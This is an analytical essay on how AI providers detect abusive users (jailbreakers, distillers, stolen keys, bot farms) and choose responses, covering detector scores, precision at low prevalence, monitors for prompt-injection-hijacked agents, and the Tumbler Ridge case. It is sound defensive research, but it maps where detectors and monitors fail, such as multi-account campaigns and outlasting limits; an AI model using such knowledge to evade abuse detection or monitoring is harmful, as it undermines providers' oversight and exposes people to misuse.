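The bans that providers impose resemble operational labels. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Some of those bans enforce regional rules, which none of Lee's classes covers. Figures on mistakes are scarcer. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful ones. About 4 percent of appeals succeeded, or 0.14 percent of all bans. Neither percentage is the error rate, because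 some wrongly banned users probably didn't appeal, and appeals don't cover accounts that should have been banned but weren't.

### Separating honest from adversarial sessions

Lee's detector uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average gap between requests is under five seconds. The training program builds many small trees, fitting each one to the errors left by those before it, and adds up their results. This method suits tables of numbers and runs quickly. Yu, Guo and colleagues used it on simulated agent sessions and found it more than nine times as fast as detectors based on language models.

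Lee trained the detector on the operational labels because those are what a provider mostly has. The training and test data shared no accounts, and the test sessions came later. Lee withheld some ready-made warning flags, such as one for templated questions, because they nearly reveal the class in the simulation. During training, Lee gave extra weight to examples of rare classes, and also to benign examples so that the detector wouldn't treat everything unusual as an attack.

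The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more adversaries, which raises recall, but usually adds false alarms, which lowers precision. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the prevalence of adversaries, which is 0.03 on the true labels.

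| Labels used for grading | Sessions labelled adversarial | Area under the curve | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Investigated | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

All three rows describe the same detector. It scores lower on the less accurate labels because many adversaries are labeled benign there, so a correct alarm can count as a mistake. In the investigated row, about 1 percent of all sessions count as false alarms, but around 2.5 percent of all sessions are adversarial ones that no analyst has confirmed. Given how well the detector does on the true labels, nearly all of the alarms counted as false were probably correct.

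Lee concludes that the detector is more accurate than the labels used to grade it, and that providers may underestimate their own detectors. This is right for the simulation, but a poor detector can also score 0.313, so that score alone doesn't show that a real detector is accurate. A provider could estimate precision better by having analysts investigate a random sample of alarms on accounts labelled benign, though this wouldn't show how many adversaries the detector had missed.

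The simulation also makes it unusually easy to learn from bad labels. Its label delays depend on an account's class, but not on how well the account hides. In reality, the accounts that escape suspension are probably the careful ones. A detector trained on real suspensions could learn to overlook them too, and its score on operational labels would then overstate its performance.

### Naming the class

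To choose a team, the detector also has to say which kind of adversary it has found. Lee scores each class with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the nine classes, including benign, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a program that labeled every session benign would be right 96.8 percent of the time.

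Lee first had the detector pick the class with the highest probability, which gave an accuracy of 98.3 percent but a macro-F1 of only 0.295. The best of the six other rules Lee tried accepts "benign" only when its probability is at least 95 percent, and otherwise chooses among the adversarial classes by the ratio of probability to threshold. This raised the macro-F1 to 0.489 and accuracy to 99.2 percent. The table gives both results against the true labels. The ranking column gives the area under each class's precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the rule.

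| Class | Ranking | F1, likeliest class | F1, best overall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.883 | 0.006 | 0.830 |
| Bot farm | 0.801 | 0.475 | 0.379 |
| Distillation | 0.794 | 0.000 | 0.653 |
| Denial of service | 0.661 | 0.616 | 0.513 |
| Credential abuse | 0.615 | 0.451 | 0.337 |
| Harmful use | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.466 |
| Data extraction | 0.135 | 0.073 | 0.184 |
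| Agentic misuse | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.042 |

The benign score raises both averages. Over the eight adversarial classes alone, the average is 0.21 under the rule that picks the most likely class and 0.43 under the best rule.

The figures for jailbreaks and distillation jump between the columns, even though the detector's probabilities are the same in both, because the large majority of sessions are benign. Suppose that 1 percent of sessions are distillation and the rest are benign, and that a pattern appears in 40 percent of distillation sessions but only 2 percent of benign ones. Out of 10,000 sessions, 40 distillation sessions and 198 benign ones have the pattern. A session with the pattern therefore has a 17 percent chance of being distillation, which is 17 times the average. But "benign" is still the most likely answer, so a detector that always picks the most likely class would never report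 distillation.

Missing labels probably make this worse. The imaginary provider identifies only a tenth of distillation sessions, so most training examples of a behaviour unique to distillers would be labelled benign. The detector would then learn to assign distillation a low probability when that behaviour appears.

Lee's best rule would reject "benign" in the example above, because its probability of 83 percent is below the 95 percent threshold. The rule would then report all 238 sessions, 198 of them honest. It works in the simulation because few honest sessions fall below the threshold. A provider with more honest customers who behave unusually than the simulation has could get many false alarms.

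No rule is best for every class. The detector scores best on denial of service when it picks the likeliest class. Another rule labels a case "benign" only if that class has a probability of at least 65 percent, and otherwise picks the likeliest of the remaining classes. This rule gives the best scores for bot farms (0.695) and credential abuse (0.608), but scores only 0.022 on distillation. Since different teams receive these cases, a provider might reasonably use a different rule for each team's queue.

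Changing the rule can't help with a class that the detector ranks badly. The detector ranks agentic misuse worst, and the simulation gives it few examples to learn from. Attacking agents appear only in the rare multi-surface campaigns, so they make up about 1 percent of adversarial accounts if all campaigns are the same size. The result is therefore weak evidence about real attacking agents, which can stand out by their speed and number of tool calls. The poor ranking for harmful use is more believable, because real cases often involve unremarkable traffic.

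### When adversaries are rarer

In Lee's test data, about one session in 31 is adversarial. Lee thinks that on a real service, anywhere from 0.01 to 5 percent of individual requests might be. The precision of a detector depends heavily on this rate:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The table applies Lee's result on the true labels, a recall of 0.993 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, to 100,000 sessions.

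| Prevalence | Adversarial sessions | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.22% | 3,220 | 3,197 | 968 | 77% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 993 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The detector has the same recall and false positive rate in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, ten out of eleven alarms are false because honest sessions far outnumber adversarial ones. To get back to 77 percent precision with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03 percent.

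A precision of 9 percent would be far too low for automatic bans, but it could still help choose sessions for a closer look. A flagged session would be about 90 times as likely to be adversarial as one picked at random. A provider with a million sessions a day would have about 11,000 flagged sessions to review, which at ten minutes each would take roughly 230 people working eight hours a day. An automatic check that uses more compute could examine them first, as in the two-stage classifier for jailbreaks.

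The calculation also treats all honest sessions alike. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) covers a related problem, recognising agents hijacked by indirect prompt injection. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, one of the paper's detectors would have a precision of 7.6 percent. That figure rose to 11.7 percent with only ordinary harmless sessions and fell to 3.9 percent with only the more difficult ones. For a provider's detector, the difficult cases would be people like model evaluators and penetration testers, so its precision would depend on how many of them the provider serves.

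Published tests often hide this problem. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. None of the eleven measured what happened when that share changed.

### Whether the detector has learned the simulator

Lee checked which inputs influenced the detector most. The average number of requests over the past seven days ranked first, followed by how much subject matter the account had covered. Next came signs of shared infrastructure, such as common devices and bursts of registrations, and then timing and safety scores. The ranking is sensible, but Lee had built the same patterns into the simulated adversaries. Lee acknowledges that the result may therefore be circular and leaves open to what extent.

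Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of artificial agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of agents built on commercial models. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless session, which is 0.5 for guessing. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52, about what guessing would score. A detector of one of the same types scored 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, so the attacks there weren't inherently hard to recognise.

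Detectors can score well on artificial data partly because the data contain accidental clues. The string "2026" appeared in about three quarters of AgentDrift's benign training sessions but in under 5 percent of the attacked ones. It came from the templates used to generate the sessions and has nothing to do with hijacking. A detector that read the session text scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but barely better than guessing on AgentDojo.

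A monitor that hadn't trained on either set did much better, scoring 0.93 on AgentDojo. It asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. But if 2 percent of sessions were attacks, only 10 percent of its alarms would be correct with an open model, and 32 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Lee's detector uses numbers instead of text, so it can't use a textual clue like "2026", but it could depend on equally artificial regularities in timing or volume. Lee calls the results on the true labels an "optimistic ceiling", which seems fair. The class scores are even less likely to carry over to other data, because changing a few settings could make distillers easier to recognise or harmful users harder. The findings about rare classes and bad labels are more robust, since they would apply to almost any data with the same imbalance.

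Lee has published the data set, so other people can test their detectors on it. It would be more useful to test Lee's detector on a simulator designed by somebody else, since a large drop in its score would suggest that it had learned Lee's assumptions.

### Judging more than one message or session

Other studies support Lee's decision to look beyond single requests. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), for example, a detector wrongly flagged 51 percent of harmless conversations when it read each message alone. That fell to 22 percent on the same conversations when it also read the user's earlier messages, and it missed slightly fewer harmful conversations too. A rate of 22 percent is still far too high for a commercial service.

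A detector needs to be designed for longer histories to benefit from them. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined several small classifiers trained on single prompts. The combination had an F1 of 0.757 on single prompts from new sources but 0.660 on conversations.

One session may also be too little to tell the classes apart. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studied users who spread a harmful project over several sessions. When a detector judged each session alone, 96.2 percent of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 44.6 percent of the attacks. The paper's own detector, which keeps a running list of the potentially harmful things each user has obtained, caught 75 percent. Its F1 of 0.84 implies that about 95 percent of its alarms were correct.

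That precision was measured on a balanced test set. If exactly half the cases were attacks, the false positive rate was about 3.6 percent. If only 1 percent of cases were attacks, about one alarm in six would be correct. The detector can also recognize only the kinds of attack that experts have described in advance, and it would miss a user who divided the project among several accounts.

A language model can miss attacks spread across sessions even when it is given everything the user has written. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a detector that read one session at a time with one that read the full log. Both lost about half their recall on attacks that were visible only across sessions, even though the log easily fitted in the model's context window. A detector that kept only the 50 most significant fragments did better. The test had only 54 scenarios in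 each of two sets, and Azarafrooz warns against drawing conclusions about rates on real services.

### False alarms on real conversations

Several recent tests take their honest users from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. People shared what they wrote in exchange for free access. The attacks in these tests come from researchers, so the false positive rates are more realistic than the recall.

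*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scored 10,654 whole conversations, of which 588 were attacks and most of the rest came from WildChat. Its detector caught 90.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless conversations, for a precision of 81.5 percent. According to the paper, this is specific enough for commercial use. But attacks made up 5.5 percent of the test, and if they made up 0.1 percent, the same detector's precision would be about 7 percent. Many of the false alarms came from role play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do, so a novelist writing a villain would be more likely than most users to be wrongly flagged.

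The false positive rate also depends on which honest users are in the test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) mixed attempts to extract system prompts with harmless conversations from three collections. Recall was 98 or 99 percent with each collection, but the false positive rate ranged from 0.1 percent on the easiest to 3.4 percent on WildChat, the most diverse. A provider whose users resemble WildChat's would get 34 times as many false alarms as it expected if it had tested only on the easiest collection.

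A threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another either. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a detector with a threshold chosen on one benchmark flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in a sample. With a threshold chosen on another benchmark, the same method flagged none of about 1,000. A provider would therefore have to set thresholds like Lee's again on its own traffic, using whatever labels it had, before relying on them.

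### Finding groups of accounts

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) comes closest to a test of distillation on real traffic. Khilar hid simulated campaigns among WildChat users. Each campaign had 50 accounts, each sending about as many requests as an ordinary user. The detector could use only the text of the requests, as if the accounts had no devices, addresses or payment cards in common.

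The detector turns each request into numbers that represent its subject and builds a weekly profile of each account. It compares the profiles with the previous month's traffic and looks for a group of accounts whose profiles have shifted in the same direction. It raises an alarm if the group stands out more than groups of ordinary users did in earlier weeks. The comparison with earlier weeks is needed because honest people also act together, for instance when hundreds of students have the same homework deadline.

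Khilar finalized the detector's design and then ran it once on 17 later weeks. Three versions of the detector caught straightforward campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of those weeks and raised false alarms in about 2 percent of weeks without a campaign. At that rate, a provider checking weekly would get about one false alarm a year. In the earlier weeks used for development, methods that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. This is good evidence that a provider can sometimes detect a campaign from a group of accounts when it can't be detected from any single account.

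However, campaigns made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no version that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05 percent. Campaigns that relay real customers' requests, as Moonshot's did, may be impossible to detect from the text alone, because the requests come from ordinary users.

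WildChat's accounts are also only approximate, because it identifies people by a scrambled form of their network address, which can merge several people into one or split one person into several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution for this reason. Its filtered version of the data has about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or 1.4 per address, so most addresses have little history. WildChat also contains only chat, not the API traffic that distillers mostly use.

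The detector flags groups of accounts that suddenly share an unusual subject, whether or not they are copying the model. When Khilar had a few accounts work through a standard set of maths problems, as a company evaluating the model might, the detector usually flagged them as readily as it flagged distillers. After an alarm, someone still has to find out why the accounts share a subject.

Khilar suggests using the method alongside shared devices and payment records. In one test, a program given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts found almost all the others from their requests. The program was also given the campaign's size and an ideal threshold, so a real provider would do worse. But the result suggests that a provider could identify the first few accounts through a shared payment card, then use the subjects of those accounts' requests to find the rest.

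## Why a single adversarial label cannot choose the response

Lee's detector was far better at separating honest from adversarial sessions than at naming the type of adversary. A provider might therefore be tempted to ignore the type and treat every flagged account the same way. The argument against doing so has five premises:

1. The response that works differs from class to class.
2. Mistakes cost different amounts, depending on the response and on who suffers from it.
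3. The owner of a flagged account may be the victim.
4. Classes come to light at different speeds, and in different units (a request, a session, an account or a group of accounts).
5. A provider can identify the class well enough to act on it.

The first four are reasons to want to know the class. The last is the weakest, because a provider may want to know the class and still be unable to find out.

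### Eight responses

Providers have used at least eight responses to adversarial users:

- They limit how much an account can do. Anthropic aimed its weekly limits for Claude subscribers partly at people who resold access.
- They cancel stolen keys and warn the owners. Fishbein's tests of leaked keys give indirect evidence of the cancellations.
- They check identities. OpenAI requires some users to prove who they are or how old they are, and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't.
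- They pass a request to a weaker model. OpenAI does this with suspected cyberattack requests in its coding tool, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*.
- They reduce what the model gives out. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons.
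- They ban accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a ban on accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.
- They sue, as Microsoft sued Storm-2139 over stolen keys.
- They tell the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

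Most of these responses do little against the wrong class of user. A rate limit stops someone from generating huge numbers of tokens, but a fraudster who needs one forged letter will never reach it. Cancelling a key works against someone who stole it, but not against a distiller who owns the account and can create another. A lawsuit needs a defendant whom the provider can name and a court can reach, so publicity may achieve more against a distiller abroad. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* cites a RAND researcher, Austin Horng-En Wang, who thinks Anthropic may have published its accusations to build a case against selling chips to Chinese companies.

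A ban looks like the exception that suits everyone, but it works badly against fleets of accounts. Anthropic calls the proxy networks behind distillation "hydra clusters", because a new account replaces each one it bans. Lee builds a milder version of this into the simulation. When the provider bans a fraction f of a capable operator's accounts, each remaining account does more work, up to three times its usual amount. The campaign's total output, compared with what it was before, is

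output = (1 − f) × min(3, 1 / (1 − f))

This stays at 100 percent until the provider has banned two thirds of the accounts, and is still 90 percent when the campaign gives up, with 70 percent of accounts banned. Lee assumed these numbers, but they show how a provider could ban accounts for weeks without slowing a campaign.

A provider can escalate without knowing a user's class, by warning an account, then limiting it, then banning it, but this does not suit every class. Lee notes that many defences work across different kinds of attack. OpenAI already escalates in part by warning users about certain violations before deactivating their accounts, and its *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and any earlier ones among the factors it considers. Escalation seems a good way to treat a novelist who keeps setting off a filter, but it suits a bot farm badly because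 the operator expected to lose the accounts anyway and can use the warning period to get more work out of them.

### Errors, victims and delays

According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a mistaken ban does much more harm than a mistaken limit because a company can lose access for all its staff at once.

A mistaken police referral could be worse. OpenAI cites the case of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer as evidence that its referrals work. Investigators accused him of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral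 may have saved the boy's life, or it may have put an innocent man in custody.

A severity score might guide the response better than the label "jailbreak" does, because a jailbreak can produce anything from a rude joke to instructions for a weapon. A provider should therefore record severity as well as class. But severity alone doesn't identify the remedy. For example, a stolen key and a flood of tokens could each cost a customer $1 million, but cancelling the key would stop only the theft.

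Stolen keys are also the main reason to think that a flagged account may belong to a victim, and a ban would hurt the victim as well as the thief. Credential abuse is only one of the eight classes, so a provider could keep a single adversarial label and make an exception for stolen keys. This might protect most victims, but it would require the provider to recognise stolen keys, which is already a form of classification.

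Providers also detect some classes sooner than others. Lee assumes that a provider identifies denial of service in under a day but takes a median of 90 days to identify distillation. The response also depends on whether the provider is acting against a single request or a fleet of accounts. It can refuse a request immediately, but it can't shut down a fleet until it knows which accounts are in the fleet.

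Classes can also be less useful when they take a long time to identify. If it takes 90 days to recognise a distiller, the provider has to decide how to respond before it knows the class. This is a good reason to start with measures that are easy to reverse and choose lasting ones later.

### A worked example

The objection to the last premise is that detectors are bad at identifying the class. A provider that relied on Lee's detector to identify it would often act on the wrong class.

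However, a detector can be unsure of the class and still help to choose a response. Suppose it gives two sessions these probabilities:

| Session | Benign | Credential abuse | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 35% |

Both sessions are 40 percent likely to be adversarial, so a detector that reports only that number can't tell them apart. The next table gives an invented cost for each of four actions in each case, on an arbitrary scale. Banning costs 70 in a case of credential abuse because it hurts the key's owner. To get the expected cost of an action, the provider multiplies each cost by its probability and adds up the results. For revoking the key in session A, that is

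0.60 × 10 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.05 × 90 = 12.25

| Action | Cost if benign | Cost if credential abuse | Cost if distillation | Expected cost, A | Expected cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Revoke the key | 10 | 5 | 90 | 12.25 | 37.75 |
| Limit reasoning output | 5 | 95 | 10 | 36.75 | 11.25 |
| Ban the account | 60 | 70 | 20 | 61.50 | 46.50 |

The provider should revoke the key in session A and limit the reasoning output in session B, although the user in each session is probably honest. In both sessions, a ban would be worse than doing nothing.

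If the provider has equal numbers of the two sessions and must choose one of these actions for all of them, the best it can do is limit the output every time, at an average cost of 24. Choosing separately brings the average down to 11.75. The detector doesn't have to be very good to be worth using. If it swaps A and B in a share e of cases, the average cost is

11.75 × (1 − e) + 37.25 × e

where 37.25 is the average cost of giving each session the other's treatment. This stays below 24 as long as the detector swaps fewer than 48 percent of them.

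The provider could revoke the key and limit the output together, which is a better reply to this example than doubting the detector. Suppose the two measures' costs to an honest customer add up to 15, while the damage from an adversary is what remains after the more effective measure (5 for credential abuse, 10 for distillation). The expected cost is then 11.25 for A and 12.75 for B, an average of 12. Choosing one measure by class has a slightly lower expected cost of 11.75, but it loses that advantage if the detector swaps more than about 1 percent of sessions.

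The value of knowing the class depends heavily on whether the provider can combine measures without doing much harm to honest customers. Two mild measures combine well, but if each of the eight classes needed its own measure, and each did 10 units of harm to an honest customer, applying all eight would do 80 units, more than the ban does in this example. Some measures also work against each other. Telling an account's owner about suspicious activity helps if the account was stolen, but if the owner is a distiller, it warns them to move to another account.

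### When one label is enough

The example leads to a general condition. Let p be the probability that a session is adversarial, and C(a, k) the cost of action a if the session belongs to class k. A single label is enough if one action has the lowest value of

(1 − p) × C(a, benign) + p × C(a, k)

for every adversarial class k. An action that is best for each class separately is also best for any mixture of them, because the expected cost of a mixture is a weighted average. If two classes have different best actions, then two sessions with the same p can need different treatment, as A and B do.

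The condition sometimes holds. Given the figures above, doing nothing is the best option for both classes whenever p is below about 5 percent. Most of a provider's traffic is probably in that range, so the provider should do nothing in most sessions, whichever class they belong to.

The condition can also hold when p is high. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the model should refuse whether the request comes from a hobbyist with a jailbreak, a thief with a stolen key or a terrorist. The condition fails again when the provider decides what to do about the account.

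### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

A provider can choose the wrong response even when it classifies a user correctly. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account that had discussed scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to police, as cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

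OpenAI would refer a case to police only if it posed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company told CityNews that it was cautious because of users' privacy and the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning.

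Some of OpenAI's staff had read the same conversations differently. They saw the writings as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. British Columbia is now suing OpenAI, alleging that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, which the company's leaders rejected, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when that report appeared.

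The shooter got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return had failed to detect the account.

O'Leary's letter describes looser referral criteria, some of which OpenAI had adopted before the shooting. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider the danger imminent. OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

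OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the whole process as it stood in April. Software flags an account, trained staff review it in context, and OpenAI bans users whose violations are serious enough. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which can lead to a referral. In October, OpenAI added milder steps for conversations that fixate on violence. ChatGPT will be able to end such a conversation, and after several of them OpenAI may pause the account and tell a teenager's parents about the pause.

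Mint gives the earlier rate of referrals as roughly 15 to 30 a year. More than 200 in one quarter is a rate of over 800 a year, at least about 27 times as many. Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't published how many of these referrals concerned specific people or led to arrests. OpenAI's first safety report, due in early 2027, may include those figures, but the company hasn't committed to that.

Whether to ban the user or call the police depended on how likely the violence was and how soon it might happen, so neither the label "adversarial" nor "harmful use" could have settled it. Using Lee's classes would have helped send the case to the trust and safety team, but that team would still have had to judge the danger.

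That judgement was harder than it may seem. OpenAI's staff also debated whether to report a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI didn't report him, and Mint reports that employees know of no violence he has committed. If OpenAI referred every user with a 2 percent chance of attacking someone, the police would visit 49 harmless people for each dangerous one. That might still be justified if the visits prevented massacres, though some of the 49 would be frightened teenagers.

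The lawsuits may now push OpenAI to report too many users. It faces 37 in the United States over the shooting, in addition to British Columbia's, according to Tom's Hardware. A provider that fails to report a killer can be sued, while most of the harm from an unnecessary police visit falls on the user.

### Trusted access and weaker models

A provider can make some of these decisions easier by finding out who its users are before anything looks suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that gives verified security professionals more help with defensive work. *Trusted Access for Cyber* adds an invitation-only level for teams that need more capable or more permissive models. Members must still follow OpenAI's ordinary rules. Anthropic has a similar programme for security work and wants one for its strongest biological capabilities.

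Checking identity would probably help less in biology, because the people in Anthropic's five biology cases seem to have been real scientists, and the question was what their work was for. A biology programme would therefore have to examine the project and the institution as well as the person.

Verifying a customer makes it less likely that the account's owner is an attacker, but doesn't make it less likely that somebody has stolen the owner's key. A key that unlocks a more permissive model is also more attractive to steal, and a provider that relaxed all its alarms for verified customers would make the theft harder to notice.

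For users it hasn't verified, OpenAI often switches models instead of refusing. When a classifier in Codex, its coding agent, detects signs of suspicious cyber activity, the whole request goes to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. The user sees a notice, and the name of the model that answered appears in the log. According to Vaughan, OpenAI can send all of an account's requests to the weaker model after repeated flags, until the user verifies through the trusted-access programme or the restriction ends.

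Developers have reported dozens of cases in which ordinary programming set off the classifier. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that this happens and invites users to report it. Dozens would be a small number for a popular product, but outsiders can't work out the error rate without knowing how many requests OpenAI reroutes.

Switching a flagged user to a weaker model does little harm when the detector is wrong, because a wrongly flagged programmer still gets an answer. But it only works against people who need the stronger model. That probably includes an attacker looking for new software flaws, while someone writing batches of political comments would hardly notice the difference.

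A wrongly deactivated account is a bigger problem. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user guesses that their account was deactivated because some administrative commands looked suspicious. The notice included no appeal form, and the user was still waiting for a reply. This is one person's side of the story, but it illustrates how much the harm from a mistake depends on what happens afterward.

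### What appeals reveal

Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many of those succeeded. The figures for July to December 2025 come from its report, as quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of bans |
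|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. People appealed about the same share of bans as before, but their appeals were three times as likely to succeed.

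Anthropic's detectors may have got worse, since a company that bans eight times as many accounts is probably acting on weaker evidence in some cases. But its reviewers could also have become more generous, or it could have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated breaches of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service. A traveller wrongly banned over location may be able to show where they live, while a security tester would find it harder to prove good intentions.

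The published totals don't separate these grounds, so they have the same weakness as a single adversarial label. If most of the successful appeals were about location, Anthropic should fix its location checks and could leave its other detectors unchanged. Separate figures for each ground would show where the mistakes are.

Even then, appeals would be a biased sample. Someone who runs 5,000 disposable accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, and counting those bans makes the share of mistakes look small.

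### The case for a yes-or-no detector

Those who favour a simple detector have a good case when the only decision is whether to block an output, because that decision must be made within seconds, long before anyone knows who the user is. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons of mass destruction, for example, can block a dangerous answer without identifying the user's motive.

A yes-or-no detector also needs fewer labels. In Lee's illustrative set of a million sessions, 15,000 are adversarial. A program can learn the difference between honest and adversarial use from all 15,000, but it can learn to recognise data extraction from only 700 of them. Some labelling errors also stop mattering. If an analyst mistakes a distiller for a jailbreaker, the label "adversarial" is still correct.

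Simple detectors can be small and easy to update. Hassan and colleagues combine classifiers of 86 million weights each, far fewer than a chatbot has. When a new kind of attack appears, they add a classifier trained on examples of it, without retraining the others. The combined detector still flagged 31 percent of harmless prompts from new sources, so simplifying a detector's task doesn't guarantee accuracy.

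But the same study provides some evidence that guessing the type of attack can help, even when the final answer is only yes or no. The basic version picks classifiers from the group at random. Adding a program that guesses which classifier best suits a prompt brought modest gains. The share of harmless prompts flagged fell from 30.7 to 28.8 percent, and the share of attacks missed fell from 34.2 to 32.5 percent. The version with this program also had fewer weights in total.

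The most serious argument for leaving the class out is that a wrong class can lead to a harmful response. If a detector mistakes a distiller for the victim of a stolen key, the provider cancels the key and notifies the distiller, who owns the account. The distiller agrees that the key was stolen, asks for a new one and perhaps gets a refund. In the opposite error, a company whose key was stolen gets a letter from the provider's lawyers accusing it of copying the model. A provider with only one label would make neither of these mistakes, though it might well ban both accounts.

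### Screening first and classifying afterwards

A provider can get much of the benefit of both approaches by asking the two questions in order. It first screens every session for signs of any kind of abuse and leaves the great majority alone. For the rest, it blocks dangerous outputs and may apply a mild, temporary limit. In a slower second step, it tries to identify the class from the account's history, its links to other accounts and, where possible, the owner's reply to a message. Lee's best decision rule follows a similar order inside a single model.

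The costs in the worked example support this order. Telling session A from session B saves an average of 12.25 compared with the best single action, so the provider should be willing to spend up to that much to find out which one it has. It should spend less if it can combine measures at low cost, and nothing on sessions that are less than about 5 percent likely to be adversarial.

The second step must allow the answer "benign", because many flagged sessions will be honest, and it should also allow "unclear". Suppose the screen catches 90 percent of adversarial sessions and the second step names the right class for 70 percent of those. Then 63 percent of adversarial sessions get the right response and the screen misses 10 percent. The remaining 27 percent would get the wrong response if the provider always had to name a class. If analysts can mark doubtful sessions as unclear, those accounts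 keep the temporary limit while the provider gathers more evidence.

This design can miss adversarial users in the first step, because a session that passes the screen never reaches the second step. A screen mainly for dangerous content would pass most distillers, whose questions look harmless. It would also pass a fleet whose accounts each behave normally. The provider therefore needs a separate check that compares accounts and can send a whole group to the second step, even if none of its sessions looked suspicious.

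The temporary limits also need an end date. In Lee's simulation, rate limits and extra monitoring expire automatically. Otherwise, an honest customer whose case no analyst reviewed would stay restricted indefinitely. But a patient distiller could wait for the limit to end, so the provider might keep watching the account more closely after lifting the restriction.
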